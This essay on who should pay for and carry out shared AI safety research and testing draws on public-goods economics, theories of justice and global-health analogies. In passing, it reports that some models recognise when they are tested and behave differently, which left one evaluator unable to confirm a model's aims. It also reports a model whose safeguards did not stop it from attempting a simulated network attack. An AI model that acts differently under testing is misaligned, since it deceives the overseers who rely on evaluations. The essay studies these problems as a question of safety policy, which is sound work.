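# Who should pay for and carry out shared AI safety research and testing

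## Shared AI safety work and the three reasons it might be owed

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing accidents, helping criminals or escaping their operators' control. Safety testing checks a particular system for those dangers. Both require money, computing power and scarce expertise. A few companies and governments do most of the work, but people in nearly every country use the systems and are affected when one fails. Who should pay for the work and who should carry it out are open questions in AI governance.

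Rwanda has no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so any such model that a Rwandan hospital or ministry uses comes from abroad. In September 2026 the country's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a meeting at the UN General Assembly that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years. "Inclusion without capacity is ceremonial," he said, according to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026). He offered Rwanda's National AI Agency as a host for testing that African countries would share. If a company in California has already tested the model that a hospital in Kigali wants to use, who, if anyone, owes Rwanda the results: the company, the US government, or rich states in general?

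Most of the world is in Rwanda's position. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and many countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. India is one of the largest AI markets. Its government announced a safety institute in January 2025 but was still advertising for a director in May 2026, according to a Hindustan Times opinion piece, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states".

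Governments have begun to ask for help with AI safety without settling who should provide it. In November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there for common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these measures into practice. Countries need this support because foreign test results may not apply locally. Models still do worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. The summit's closing appeal, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Because it addresses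 all of them and contains no firm funding commitments, each can wait for the others to invest. Guterres has also proposed a fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* points out that the appeal names no donors for it.

### What the work consists of and who does it

The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compiled with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts technical safety research into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, for instance by measuring how much more an attacker could do with a model than without it. Work during development is meant to make the model itself safer, for instance by filtering weapons-relevant material out of its training data. Control means monitoring a system in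 use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing the rest of society for failures, through measures such as patching vulnerable software faster or screening commercial synthetic DNA orders.

Testing falls mostly under risk assessment. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the testers had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot had promised to let anyone download the model, so the findings mattered well beyond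 Britain and America. The two institutes published them, so a security official in Kigali could read them even though Rwanda had not paid for any of the work.

Tests like this depend on research. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its tests of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of whether the model had the aims Anthropic intended. A method that solved this problem would help every tester, including those who had paid nothing towards finding it.

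The contributors to the Singapore Consensus give a rough picture of who does safety work. They come from developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba), government institutes (including the British, Japanese and South Korean ones), universities such as Berkeley and Tsinghua, and nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety. The developers are in a much stronger position than the others because they hold the models. Companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products, according to a UN panel finding reported by The Next Web (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some testing, under competitive, reputational and legal pressure, but that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent about working with outside assessors. It also reports no known outside test of a Chinese system before release, as of January 2026. The Kimi K3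 assessment does not quite fill that gap, since it appeared a week after Moonshot had released the model.

### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

Neighbours on a dark lane might chip in for a street lamp. Its light is a *public good* because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and the neighbours can't easily keep anyone from using it. A neighbour who enjoys the light and pays nothing is *free-riding*, and if enough neighbours plan to do that, the lane stays dark. If they put a gate across the lane and give keys only to those who paid, many people can still use the light at once, but those who didn't pay can't get in. The light is then a *club good*.

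Some safety work is available to everyone, such as a published test method. Other work is restricted, such as a report on an unreleased model that the developer sends only to governments it has agreements with. Even that report can benefit outsiders, because once the developer repairs a fault described in it, the fault no longer threatens anyone. *Shared safety work* therefore means AI safety research, testing and supporting infrastructure that benefits people beyond those who pay for it, whether or not they can read the results. A company's check that its chatbot quotes the right refund policy mostly falls outside this definition. Plenty of work lies in between, and sorting it is the first of the tasks below.

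Shared safety work tends to be undersupplied. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the standard economic explanation in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: a company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but cannot capture the whole benefit, so it invests too little. States have the same incentive, and they also worry that rivals who spend less on safety will put the savings into more powerful AI. The inputs are ordinary private goods. An engineer testing one model cannot test another at the same time, and an hour of computing time can be used only once. The resulting knowledge may spread freely, but somebody has to pay to produce it.

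The same researchers see a danger in calling AI safety a global public good. People now often hold the leading developers and the states that host them responsible for safety, and reasonably so. That responsibility may weaken if the whole world is expected to contribute. Anyone who proposes to split the cost widely should be able to explain why the companies that build the models are not paying it themselves.

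### The three grounds

The economics explains why shared AI safety work gets too little money, but it doesn't give any particular payer a reason to contribute. There are three main reasons why a payer might owe a contribution.

One reason is **justice**. A duty of justice is a duty to give others what they have a claim to, so failing in it wrongs them. On this view, Rwanda can ask for the test results as its due, perhaps because its people bear a risk that others profit from, or because it is unfair that only rich countries can protect themselves.

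A duty of **beneficence** is a duty to help others. Pierson and Millum (2018), in *Health Research Priority Setting*, explain that the helper usually decides whom to help and how, and no particular person has a right to the help. They distinguish this from the duty of easy rescue, which applies when someone can provide a great benefit with little sacrifice. In the standard example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a pond while only muddying their clothes, and so owes the child that help. Sending Rwanda existing results might come close to an easy rescue, provided attackers could not also learn from them, but building a testing laboratory in Kigali would not.

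Under **mutual benefit**, each contributor pays because it gains more than it spends, not because it has a duty to. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but work together on aviation safety information and standards. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI companies and countries have similar reasons to cooperate on some safety research, since an incident anywhere can make people everywhere wary of the technology. On this basis, Rwanda would get the results because sharing them makes the contributors safer or helps them sell more.

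In practice the choice of ground decides how much a recipient can rely on.

| Ground | Can the recipient complain if nothing comes? | May the giver stop? | May anyone enforce payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Yes, the giver has wronged it | Not while the claim stands | In principle, yes |
| Beneficence | Usually not; in an easy rescue, yes | It may switch to other recipients or other kinds of help, but not give up helping altogether | Traditionally not; for easy rescue, opinions differ |
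| Mutual benefit | Only if the giver made a promise | Yes, once the gain no longer covers the cost, unless an agreement binds it | As far as the contributors have agreed |

The last column is the least settled. Philosophers have often treated enforceability as what distinguishes duties of justice from other duties. Yet France and Germany punish people who fail to carry out an easy rescue, and governments tax their residents to fund foreign aid without first deciding which reason justifies it.

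Britain's dealings with Washington in the autumn of 2026 illustrate the other two columns. Britain has no major AI developer of its own (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent is American), and its AI Security Institute sees new models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome",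 according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

If access was a kindness, Britain had little to complain about in September. If it was a bargain, Washington could suspend it after deciding the terms were poor, and Britain's best reply was to point out what Americans gain from British testing. The request wronged someone only if Britain had a claim to test the models, or if the people exposed to them had a claim to independent testing. Whether such a claim holds matters far more to Rwanda than to Britain, because Britain has what Business Standard calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, while Rwanda has much less to offer in a bargain.

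### Why writers on AI look to global health

Ethicists have debated similar questions about medical research for decades. The figures that Pierson and Millum use are old, in 2009 dollars, and partly rough estimates. They put the world's spending on health research at about $240 billion a year, of which $214 billion, almost 90%, came from high-income countries. Companies supplied roughly 60% of the rich countries' money, governments 30%, and foundations, charities and other sources the remaining 10%. International bodies such as the World Health Organization together spent just under $1 billion.

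Most of this research concerns the illnesses of people who are well off by world standards. Chagas disease, which can cause heart failure and sudden death, mainly affects poor people in Latin America, and funders have badly neglected it. Some benefits do reach poorer countries, as when publicly funded research produced polio vaccines that protected children in rich countries first and children in poorer ones later. Many critics call the overall pattern unjust. But even if the world should spend more on the diseases of the poor, no particular funder is necessarily obliged to. A national agency may focus on its own residents, a drug company on products it can sell, and a charity on its stated mission, and each can think that global justice is someone else's job. People still disagree about whether correcting the pattern is a debt or charity.

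In AI, as in health research, a few rich countries and their companies produce most of the knowledge, others could use it at little extra cost, and trouble in one place spreads to the next. Blomquist and colleagues accordingly group AI safety with pandemic prevention, climate change and nuclear safety. Pierson and Millum work out which populations governments, international bodies, nonprofits and companies should each fund research for, which gives writers on AI a practical starting point. But they treat every funder's budget as fixed, so they leave open how much each should pay. Blomquist and colleagues still list the fair distribution of costs among the problems to be solved for AI safety.

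Frontier AI developers build the systems whose dangers need testing, whereas no drug company created Chagas disease. The health debate therefore has no equally obvious party to charge for most of its costs. When an interviewer in Bridgetown asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes, allAfrica reports.

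Anyone dividing the cost and labour of AI safety therefore has to make several decisions in order. They first have to decide which work is shared and which is a developer's own job. They then have to decide whether others should contribute to the shared part for reasons of justice, beneficence or mutual benefit, and check whether each argument taken from global health also holds for AI. Only then does it make sense to assign duties to governments, international bodies, charities and companies, and to calculate what each should pay. Last, they have to decide how to collect and spend the research money, and who tests which models.

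## Deciding which safety work is shared and which is a developer's own job

Car makers test their brakes, which makes pedestrians safer, but pedestrians don't pay for the tests because the cars create the danger. Almost any test of a powerful AI model also benefits people who didn't pay for it, so by the broad definition almost all of this testing counts as shared. Three questions help separate the testing whose cost others might reasonably share from the testing that is the developer's own job.

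The first consideration is who can use the result. A licence that lets everyone copy a method does not give everyone the means to run it. The foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who benefits. The data, computing power and expertise needed to run an open system are often held elsewhere.

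The next question is whom the holder of a piece of safety work can exclude from it, and whether it should. If it can exclude people who don't pay, a fee may cover the cost. Sometimes security requires restricting access regardless of the finances. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that tests of a model's ability to help with biological or nuclear weapons involve information that governments guard. They think rivals could more safely work together on shared protocols and on verification, meaning ways to check another party's claims about its AI.

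The third and final question is whether anyone would need the work if this one product did not exist. The economic definition of a public good does not include this question. But knowledge about one company's model can spread as easily as knowledge about models in general, so without the third question a company could present most of its own testing as a public good.

Here is how five common kinds of work come out.

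| Work | Who can use the result? | Whom can the holder shut out? | Needed without this one product? | Where the bill starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | Anyone with a model and the computing power | Nobody, after publication | Yes | Shared |
| A test set that loses its value once published | Whoever holds it, and people who see the scores | Everyone, including the developers under test | Yes | Shared |
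| The evaluation of one company's model | Mainly the developer; buyers and governments if they see the report | Anyone who has not seen the report | No | The developer |
| A system for reporting incidents | Anyone who can read the reports | Non-members, if the reports stay confidential | Yes | Shared, except that each developer pays for its own reports |
| An international scientific assessment | Anyone | Nobody, after publication | Yes | Shared |

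An alignment method is a way of making a model behave as its developers intend. A published method is the simplest case of shared safety work, but some alignment methods also make models more capable, which complicates sharing them with rivals.

A test set is a collection of tasks with known answers. If those answers get into a model's training data, the model may recall them instead of working them out, which researchers call contamination. Schaeffer (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, studies how it affects tests in which a model has to write out a solution. Many testers can share a secret test set, but every leak makes it less useful to the others. The developers whose models it will test can't have access to it, even though they may well be paying for it. The original *Singapore Consensus* (2025) also calls for testers to maintain such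 resources over time. A one-off grant isn't enough for that, because somebody has to keep writing new questions.

When a project evaluates one company's model, usually only part of the work fails the third question. The simulated corporate network on which the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 would have been worth building even if Moonshot, the model's developer, had never existed, but running Kimi K3 on it was useful only because Moonshot had built that model. It therefore makes sense to classify each task separately rather than the project as a whole, and the bill for one project may need to be split. Governments may still have good reasons to run some tests themselves, and who should then pay is a separate decision.

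Incident reporting also includes both shared work and work for each developer. The database, the common form and the staff who look for patterns serve everyone. When a company's agent deletes a customer's files, it is that company's job to find out why and write that up.

Safety work can be shared even when one party pays for all of it. Britain, for example, funded a scientific report on the state of AI safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The article also mentions a forthcoming report from the Global South and calls for more coherence among such efforts.

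### What the public-goods framework adds

In a March 2025 paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Blomquist and colleagues distinguish AI safety from the tools for producing it. If AI systems everywhere are safe, everyone benefits and nobody can be excluded. The tools include technical standards, testing software and trained staff, and some of these are scarce or easy to restrict. So a government can accept that AI safety is a global public good and still refuse to treat a particular tool as one.

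How people define the shared good also matters. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international documents from 2024. One concentrates on safety protocols, another on scientific knowledge, and a third on the ability to govern AI, while the UN's advisory body adds institutional capacity and infrastructure for development. Each addition may be worthwhile but raises the shared cost, so a finance ministry should ask which version it is signing up to.

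Some public goods don't need shared funding, because certain actors gain enough from them to provide them whatever others do. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a *privileged group*. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might fill this role in AI safety, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect other people. Satellite navigation is an older example of a good that one country can provide for all. Even a country that could provide such a good may hesitate, because leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that can afford it, as Anomaly (2009) notes in *Book Review*, a review of the economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods.

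Relying on a privileged group has drawbacks too. A sole funder tends to decide what gets built, so a test suite that the US government funds for its own purposes may contain nothing in Kinyarwanda. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them.

The researchers warn that making safety a collective responsibility may dilute the responsibility of the leading developers. They would match each solution to its problem. An international agreement may waste time if one organisation can carry out the safety measure effectively, but pressing individual firms may waste time if the measure needs coordination between countries. The researchers also warn that companies may invest less in safety if everyone expects them to share every advance.

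That seems right, and it makes the third question more important. A developer remains responsible for its own product no matter how many countries agree that safety benefits everyone.

### The Venice statement

The best-known statement of the idea had come six months earlier from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. Their three-day meeting in Venice in September 2024 included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which treats all of AI safety as a global public good because the risks are global, but doesn't call for shared funding of all safety work.

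The statement assigns most of the work on particular models to developers. A developer whose model exceeds agreed levels of capability would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the model's design is safe, and independent auditors would check it. Weaker models would need only limited testing. States would set up authorities to handle incidents and coordinate through an international body. The statement also proposes Global AI Safety and Verification Funds for independent research, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

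This is close to the division that follows from the three questions, but it leaves two gaps. "A significant fraction" could mean almost any amount, and the role of companies in the funds is unclear. In one passage, governments and philanthropists are supposed to pay so that the research stays independent, while another includes corporations among those who should make the funds possible. Developers have the money and an obvious reason to contribute, but researchers who check developers' claims shouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill. Requiring developers to pay into a fund they don't control might meet both concerns.

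### A test suite that everyone wants and nobody builds

Suppose a test suite would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five developers and $6 million to everyone else combined. The total value is 5 × 4 + 6 = $26 million, so building it would leave the world $16 million better off. But nobody builds it, because a developer acting alone would spend $10 million to gain $4 million, and everyone else, even if they could act as one buyer, would spend $10 million to gain $6 million.

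In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett gives the general condition for goods that come whole or not at all. The trouble arises when

total benefit > cost > largest single benefit.

Here 26 > 10 > 6. If one developer valued the suite at $12 million, it would gain by building the suite alone, and the developers would be what Olson called a privileged group.

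Barrett thinks countries will probably manage to supply such a good if they coordinate their contributions, as European countries did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN under a treaty of 1953. The arithmetic shows why coordination is still awkward. If all five developers split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out 2 ahead. But a developer that drops out while the other four carry on gets the full 4 for nothing. Three developers would still come out ahead if they paid about 3.3 each, but two would not, because each would pay 5 for something worth 4. Since any three developers are enough to fund the suite, each has a reason to hope that three others will pay for it.

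Now suppose that the builder can lock the suite and charge for access. One developer spends 10, uses the suite itself, and charges each of the other four 2. It gains 4 from use and 8 in fees, so it comes out 2 ahead, as does each of its customers. An independent testing company could also build the suite, since five fees of 3 would bring in 15. Charging for access turns the suite from a public good into a club good, which can be restricted to those who pay and isn't depleted by use. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) explains that interests are typically easiest to align around goods of this kind.

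Restricting the suite to paying users can also waste value. Suppose the other potential users are 60 hospitals and regulators, each of which values the suite at $100,000. A single price of $3 million would exclude them all and lose $6 million of value, even though giving them access would cost almost nothing. A lower price for these users would fix that, if the seller can tell who should get it.

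Some benefits can't be limited to subscribers. If the suite makes models safer, a patient in Kigali gains whether or not her hospital subscribed. This doesn't matter much here, since the developers' own benefits come to $20 million and the cost is only $10 million. But if the suite were worth just $1.5 million to each developer, the five together would pay at most $7.5 million. The project would still be worth doing, because the $6 million in benefits to others would bring the total to $13.5 million, but it would need at least $2.5 million from the public. This is the kind of calculation to ask for when a developer says that a shared tool needs a subsidy.

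### When contributions add up and when they don't

The example assumes that only the total paid matters. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions to a public good can combine in other ways. If contributors provide amounts x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the amount everyone enjoys may be

- the sum, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ;
- the best single effort, the largest of the x's;
- the effort of the weakest participant, the smallest of the x's.

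The value of incident reports is roughly the sum of what everyone contributes, since each report adds something to the record. Barrett observes that when one party contributes more to a good of this kind, others often cut back.

The search for a new method needs only one laboratory to succeed. Once one finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving differently because it recognises a test, for example, the others don't have to find it again.

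*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts Hirshleifer's illustration of the weakest participant, in which people on an island build dykes against the sea. If nine dykes are two metres high and the tenth is one metre, the island has one metre of protection.

Hirshleifer found that too little effort is a milder problem when a good depends on the weakest participant than when it depends on everyone's total effort, and a worse problem when it depends on the best single effort. An islander who builds a low dyke gets flooded along with everyone else, so he gains little by shirking. But a laboratory that leaves a search to others may get the whole result without doing any of the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who chose in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed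 the prediction.

By contrast, the United States supplied the polio vaccines, Barrett's example of best-effort goods, because the benefit to Americans alone exceeded the cost. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research on both vaccines, which the whole world now uses. A party will reliably supply a best-effort good if it is large enough to gain from doing so alone, but supply is less reliable when several similar parties can each wait for the others.

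Weakest-participant goods pose a different problem because the weakest participant may be willing to contribute but unable to. Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it. Barrett, using figures for 1967, estimates the benefits at $1.35 billion a year, compared with about $100 million in outside help over roughly a decade. Yet some poor countries lacked the means to do their part, voluntary contributions from richer ones were small, and the effort nearly failed.

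Different groups should therefore pay for discovering an AI safety method and for getting everyone to adopt it. Money for discovery should go to the few teams most likely to succeed, with some duplication because nobody knows in advance which will. Those who would gain most from the method are the natural funders, together or alone. Money for adoption has to reach the places where the method is missing, so Blomquist and colleagues recommend basic safety and monitoring capabilities wherever people develop or deploy AI.

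This applies only to systems capable enough to do the damage in question, because a weak model from a small start-up doesn't undo the safeguards on a strong one. Among capable systems, one gap can matter a great deal, since an attacker will use a downloadable model if it is as useful to them as the best-guarded commercial one. The right remedy depends on why the gap exists. If a regulator in a poor country can't afford to check the models its hospitals use, it needs money, and people whom its failures would affect have a reason to provide some. A well-funded developer that has skipped a known safeguard should be required to add it, because a subsidy would reward the delay.

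### Two ways to sort wrongly

It is a mistake to call a company's product testing a public good and have taxpayers pay for it. The simplest check is whether the work would stop if the company withdrew the product. If so, it is product testing. Other signs are a schedule that follows the company's release date and a publicly funded report that is withheld from the public without a security reason. The wording of a grant application is weaker evidence, because companies can present capability progress as safety progress, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-washing. A developer that doesn't pay to test its own models also has less reason to make them easy to test.

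The opposite mistake is to leave shared work to whichever firm needs it first. Apollo Research's difficulty with Claude 4.6 was discovered because an outside evaluator was examining that model. If Anthropic alone had to pay for a general solution, every other developer would benefit from waiting, and a developer that never invited an evaluator might not learn that it had the problem. One sign of this mistake is that several companies privately build nearly the same tool. Another is that each company's tests are so specific to its own product that nobody can compare the scores.

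Work that no company has started is harder to spot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects such gaps in exploratory safety research, where high upfront costs add to the free-riding problem. Public grants are the usual remedy. The paper also considers requiring developers to buy insurance from a company they jointly own, which would in effect make them all join a shared research venture.

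Both mistakes are easier to avoid when the budget lists tasks separately. A developer that asks for public money to test its next model should have to say how much of the money would fund tools its competitors could also use, and on what terms competitors would get those tools.

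## Justice: when paying for safety is owed to others

A developer that pays to test its own models may simply be looking after its customers, or it may be meeting an obligation to everyone its models could harm. The difference matters when money runs short, because a company is free to drop a service that customers no longer value but not testing that it owes to others.

*Global health and national borders* (Johri, Chung and colleagues, 2012) reviews four theories of justice and what they imply rich countries owe to the health of people elsewhere. It describes duties of justice as precise, owed to identifiable people, and in principle enforceable by law. Anyone making a claim of justice therefore has to specify who owes what to whom. Four arguments could do this for shared AI safety work, but each depends on facts about AI. Philosophers developed much of the reasoning behind them in debates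 about poverty and disease.

### Those who create the risk

The most direct argument is the polluter-pays principle.

1. Whoever imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it owes them reasonable protection.
2. Frontier developers impose such risks on people around the world.
3. Reasonable protection includes testing the models and finding out how to make them safer.
4. So frontier developers owe those people testing and safety research.

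The closest argument in global health comes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, although he objects to a set of rules and not to any one product. *Human Rights and Global Health* (Pogge 2005) argues that governments violate human rights when they impose rules that foreseeably and avoidably deprive people of things like food or basic health care. His main example is the world trade rules on patents. A patent gives a drug's inventor a temporary monopoly, so the drug sells far above the cost of making it, and companies have little reason to study diseases whose sufferers can't pay. Pogge proposes that governments reward inventors according to how much disease their drugs prevent and let anyone copy the drugs, which he estimates would cost $45–90 billion a year. He argues that because a workable alternative exists, rich countries that keep the present rules are harming the poor and not just failing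 to help them. Most people think the duty not to harm is strict and covers foreigners as much as neighbours.

Johri and colleagues record two objections to Pogge's argument. One is that the poor might be no better off without a global order. Pogge answers that the right comparison is with a feasible set of rules under which fewer people would go without their rights. The other is that bad local government explains much of the poverty. He replies that local and global causes interact, and that identifying one doesn't remove responsibility for the other. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how to split the responsibility, which anyone dividing the cost of AI safety research and testing needs to know.

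The AI version of the argument is simpler because the developer itself builds and releases the model. The argument still needs evidence that the risk is serious, that the developer causes it, and that the people exposed haven't agreed to it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. Assuming business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. These numbers are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and a $100 billion loss is a much lower threshold than a million deaths. The experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governance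 bodies were the most responsible. But the survey's definition of responsibility included the ability to fix a problem, so this ranking doesn't show who created the risks.

It is harder to say who causes the risk when a criminal misuses a model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers developers who let users decide how much risk an AI agent takes. This may reduce the developers' legal liability, but they would still be responsible for building tools that help people do harm more effectively. The criminal shares the blame but is unlikely to pay for safety research.

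People agree to the risks of AI to different degrees. A hospital in Kigali that buys a model accepts some of its risks. The hospital's patients may have had no say, and a farmer who has never used AI certainly hasn't agreed to the risk that someone will use it to attack the power grid.

Biologists have had a similar argument about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Critics said it was wrong for scientists to put the public at serious risk without its consent or adequate input. Selgelid's analysis for the US government, *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), proposed that decisions should reflect citizens' values and attitudes to risk, and that a study is more acceptable the more widely other countries accept it.

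No company can ask eight billion people one by one, so collective approval of this kind is probably the best available substitute. Frontier AI doesn't clearly have it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is, among other things, "strong public buy-in". The signatures show that many people object, but not what most of the world thinks.

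The legal scholar George Fletcher argues that someone who creates a "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm", compared with any risk the victim creates, should be liable for the damage even without having been careless. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites his argument in comparing AI with nuclear power. A developer could reply that everyone imposes risks on other people, for instance by driving, but two drivers endanger each other about equally. The developer's risk to the farmer fits Fletcher's description well.

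The polluter-pays argument covers only protection from risks that the payer creates. On this argument, Moonshot should have paid for a proper test of Kimi K3's safeguards, and Britain could fairly ask for some of its costs back. But Moonshot wouldn't have to fund an AI industry in Rwanda.

### Those who profit from it

Sometimes the party that created a risk can't pay. The beneficiary-pays principle brings in others.

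1. Whoever profits from an activity that endangers other people owes a share of the cost of protecting them.
2. Investors, chip makers and governments that tax the industry profit from frontier AI.
3. So they owe a share of the cost of safety work.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that AI firms make large private gains but leave others with many of the burdens, such as the time users spend checking false answers and the loss of privacy. However, this evidence is about the firms, which the polluter-pays principle already covers. To justify making investors or governments pay too, we would need evidence of how much each gains and how much danger it faces itself.

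In global health, Pogge derives the duty from the harm that the rules of the global order do, though unequal benefit is also part of his case. Johri and colleagues report his complaint that the order's benefits go mainly to the rich, and they add that an independent commission found the same of the system for developing medicines. Selgelid comes closer to the beneficiary-pays principle when he says that risky research is harder to justify if the danger falls on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody compensates them for the damage.

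Gain alone seems too weak a basis for a debt. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares gains from AI without having chosen to, and a hospital in Kigali gains if a model helps it find tumours. If every gain created a debt, the hospital would owe money too. It would be better to restrict the first premise to those who knowingly take a profit they could have refused, and who come out ahead after counting the danger to themselves. A venture capital fund would then owe something, while the teacher and the hospital probably wouldn't. (Whether people who share a scheme should each pay a fair part of it is a separate matter, which belongs with mutual benefit.)

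Even with that restriction, the principle is most useful as a fallback, for example when a developer has gone bankrupt and its investors have kept the profits.

### Those who have too little

A third argument starts from what people lack and not from what anyone has done to them.

1. Nobody deserves to be much less safe because of where they were born.
2. Present spending on AI safety leaves people in poorer countries much less safe than people in richer ones, and the world could change this at a reasonable cost.
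3. So people in poorer countries have a claim to a larger share of the research.

Malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis caused 21% of the global disease burden but received 0.31% of global health research funding, according to figures from the early 2000s that Pogge cites. Of 1,393 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, only 13 were specifically for tropical diseases, and five came out of veterinary research. Mulumba, Oga and colleagues complain in *Enforceable Commitments to Global Health Needed to Fulfill Rights* (2025) that institutions in rich countries still control much of the research agenda.

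An AI version would need comparable figures about safety. Figures on computing power aren't a good substitute, because they show who can do the research, not who goes unprotected. If a company in California repairs a fault in its model, the repair also protects patients in Kigali, even if Rwanda has no testing laboratory. The inequality matters where safety work done elsewhere doesn't protect people, as when nobody has tested a medical model in Kinyarwanda or when a regulator has no staff who can interpret a safety report.

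There is also a risk of letting poorer governments off too lightly. Ngosso (2023) argues in *What, if anything at all, do African societies themselves owe* that African governments have the primary responsibility for their citizens' health and shouldn't shift it onto rich countries. Few have met the health spending target they set in the Abuja declaration. Yet Rwanda, Tanzania and Botswana have at times done well at preventing deaths in childbirth, so he thinks poverty isn't a full explanation.

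Ngosso would assign responsibility for local problems mainly by role, which puts a country's own government first, and for cross-border problems mainly by capacity. If AI problems divide the same way, Rwanda's government should lead in checking whether a chatbot directs patients to the right clinic, while testing a model that can break into networks anywhere should fall to whoever is able to do it.

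### Rights to safety and to science

The fourth argument appeals to human rights.

1. Everyone has a human right to security and a right to share in the benefits of science.
2. Where powerful AI is in use, people can't fully enjoy these rights without some shared safety work.
3. If a person's own state can't provide that work, other states that can do so have a back-up duty.
4. So those states owe the person at least a basic minimum of it.

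The philosopher Henry Shue, whose theory is another of the four that Johri and colleagues review, calls security and subsistence *basic rights* because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without them. He argues that a right to security requires police and courts, not only that people leave each other alone. He says each basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people of it, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have lost it.

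For AI, these duties would fall on different parties. A developer should not release a model that endangers people's security, its government should stop it from doing so, and other states should help people whom both have failed. Shue treats help from abroad as a backup for when the national government lacks the will or capacity to act.

The right to science appears in Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a 1966 covenant made it binding on the states that ratify it. The United States, home to most frontier developers, has never ratified the covenant. The law on health is more developed. Mulumba and colleagues cite General Comment 14, in which a UN committee calls for collective action where a country lacks resources. But they concede that states' duties to people abroad can't be bindingly enforced, so donors can withdraw without legal consequences, as the United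 States did from key health commitments in early 2025. A Rwandan official could likewise cite a right to AI safety research, but would have trouble enforcing it.

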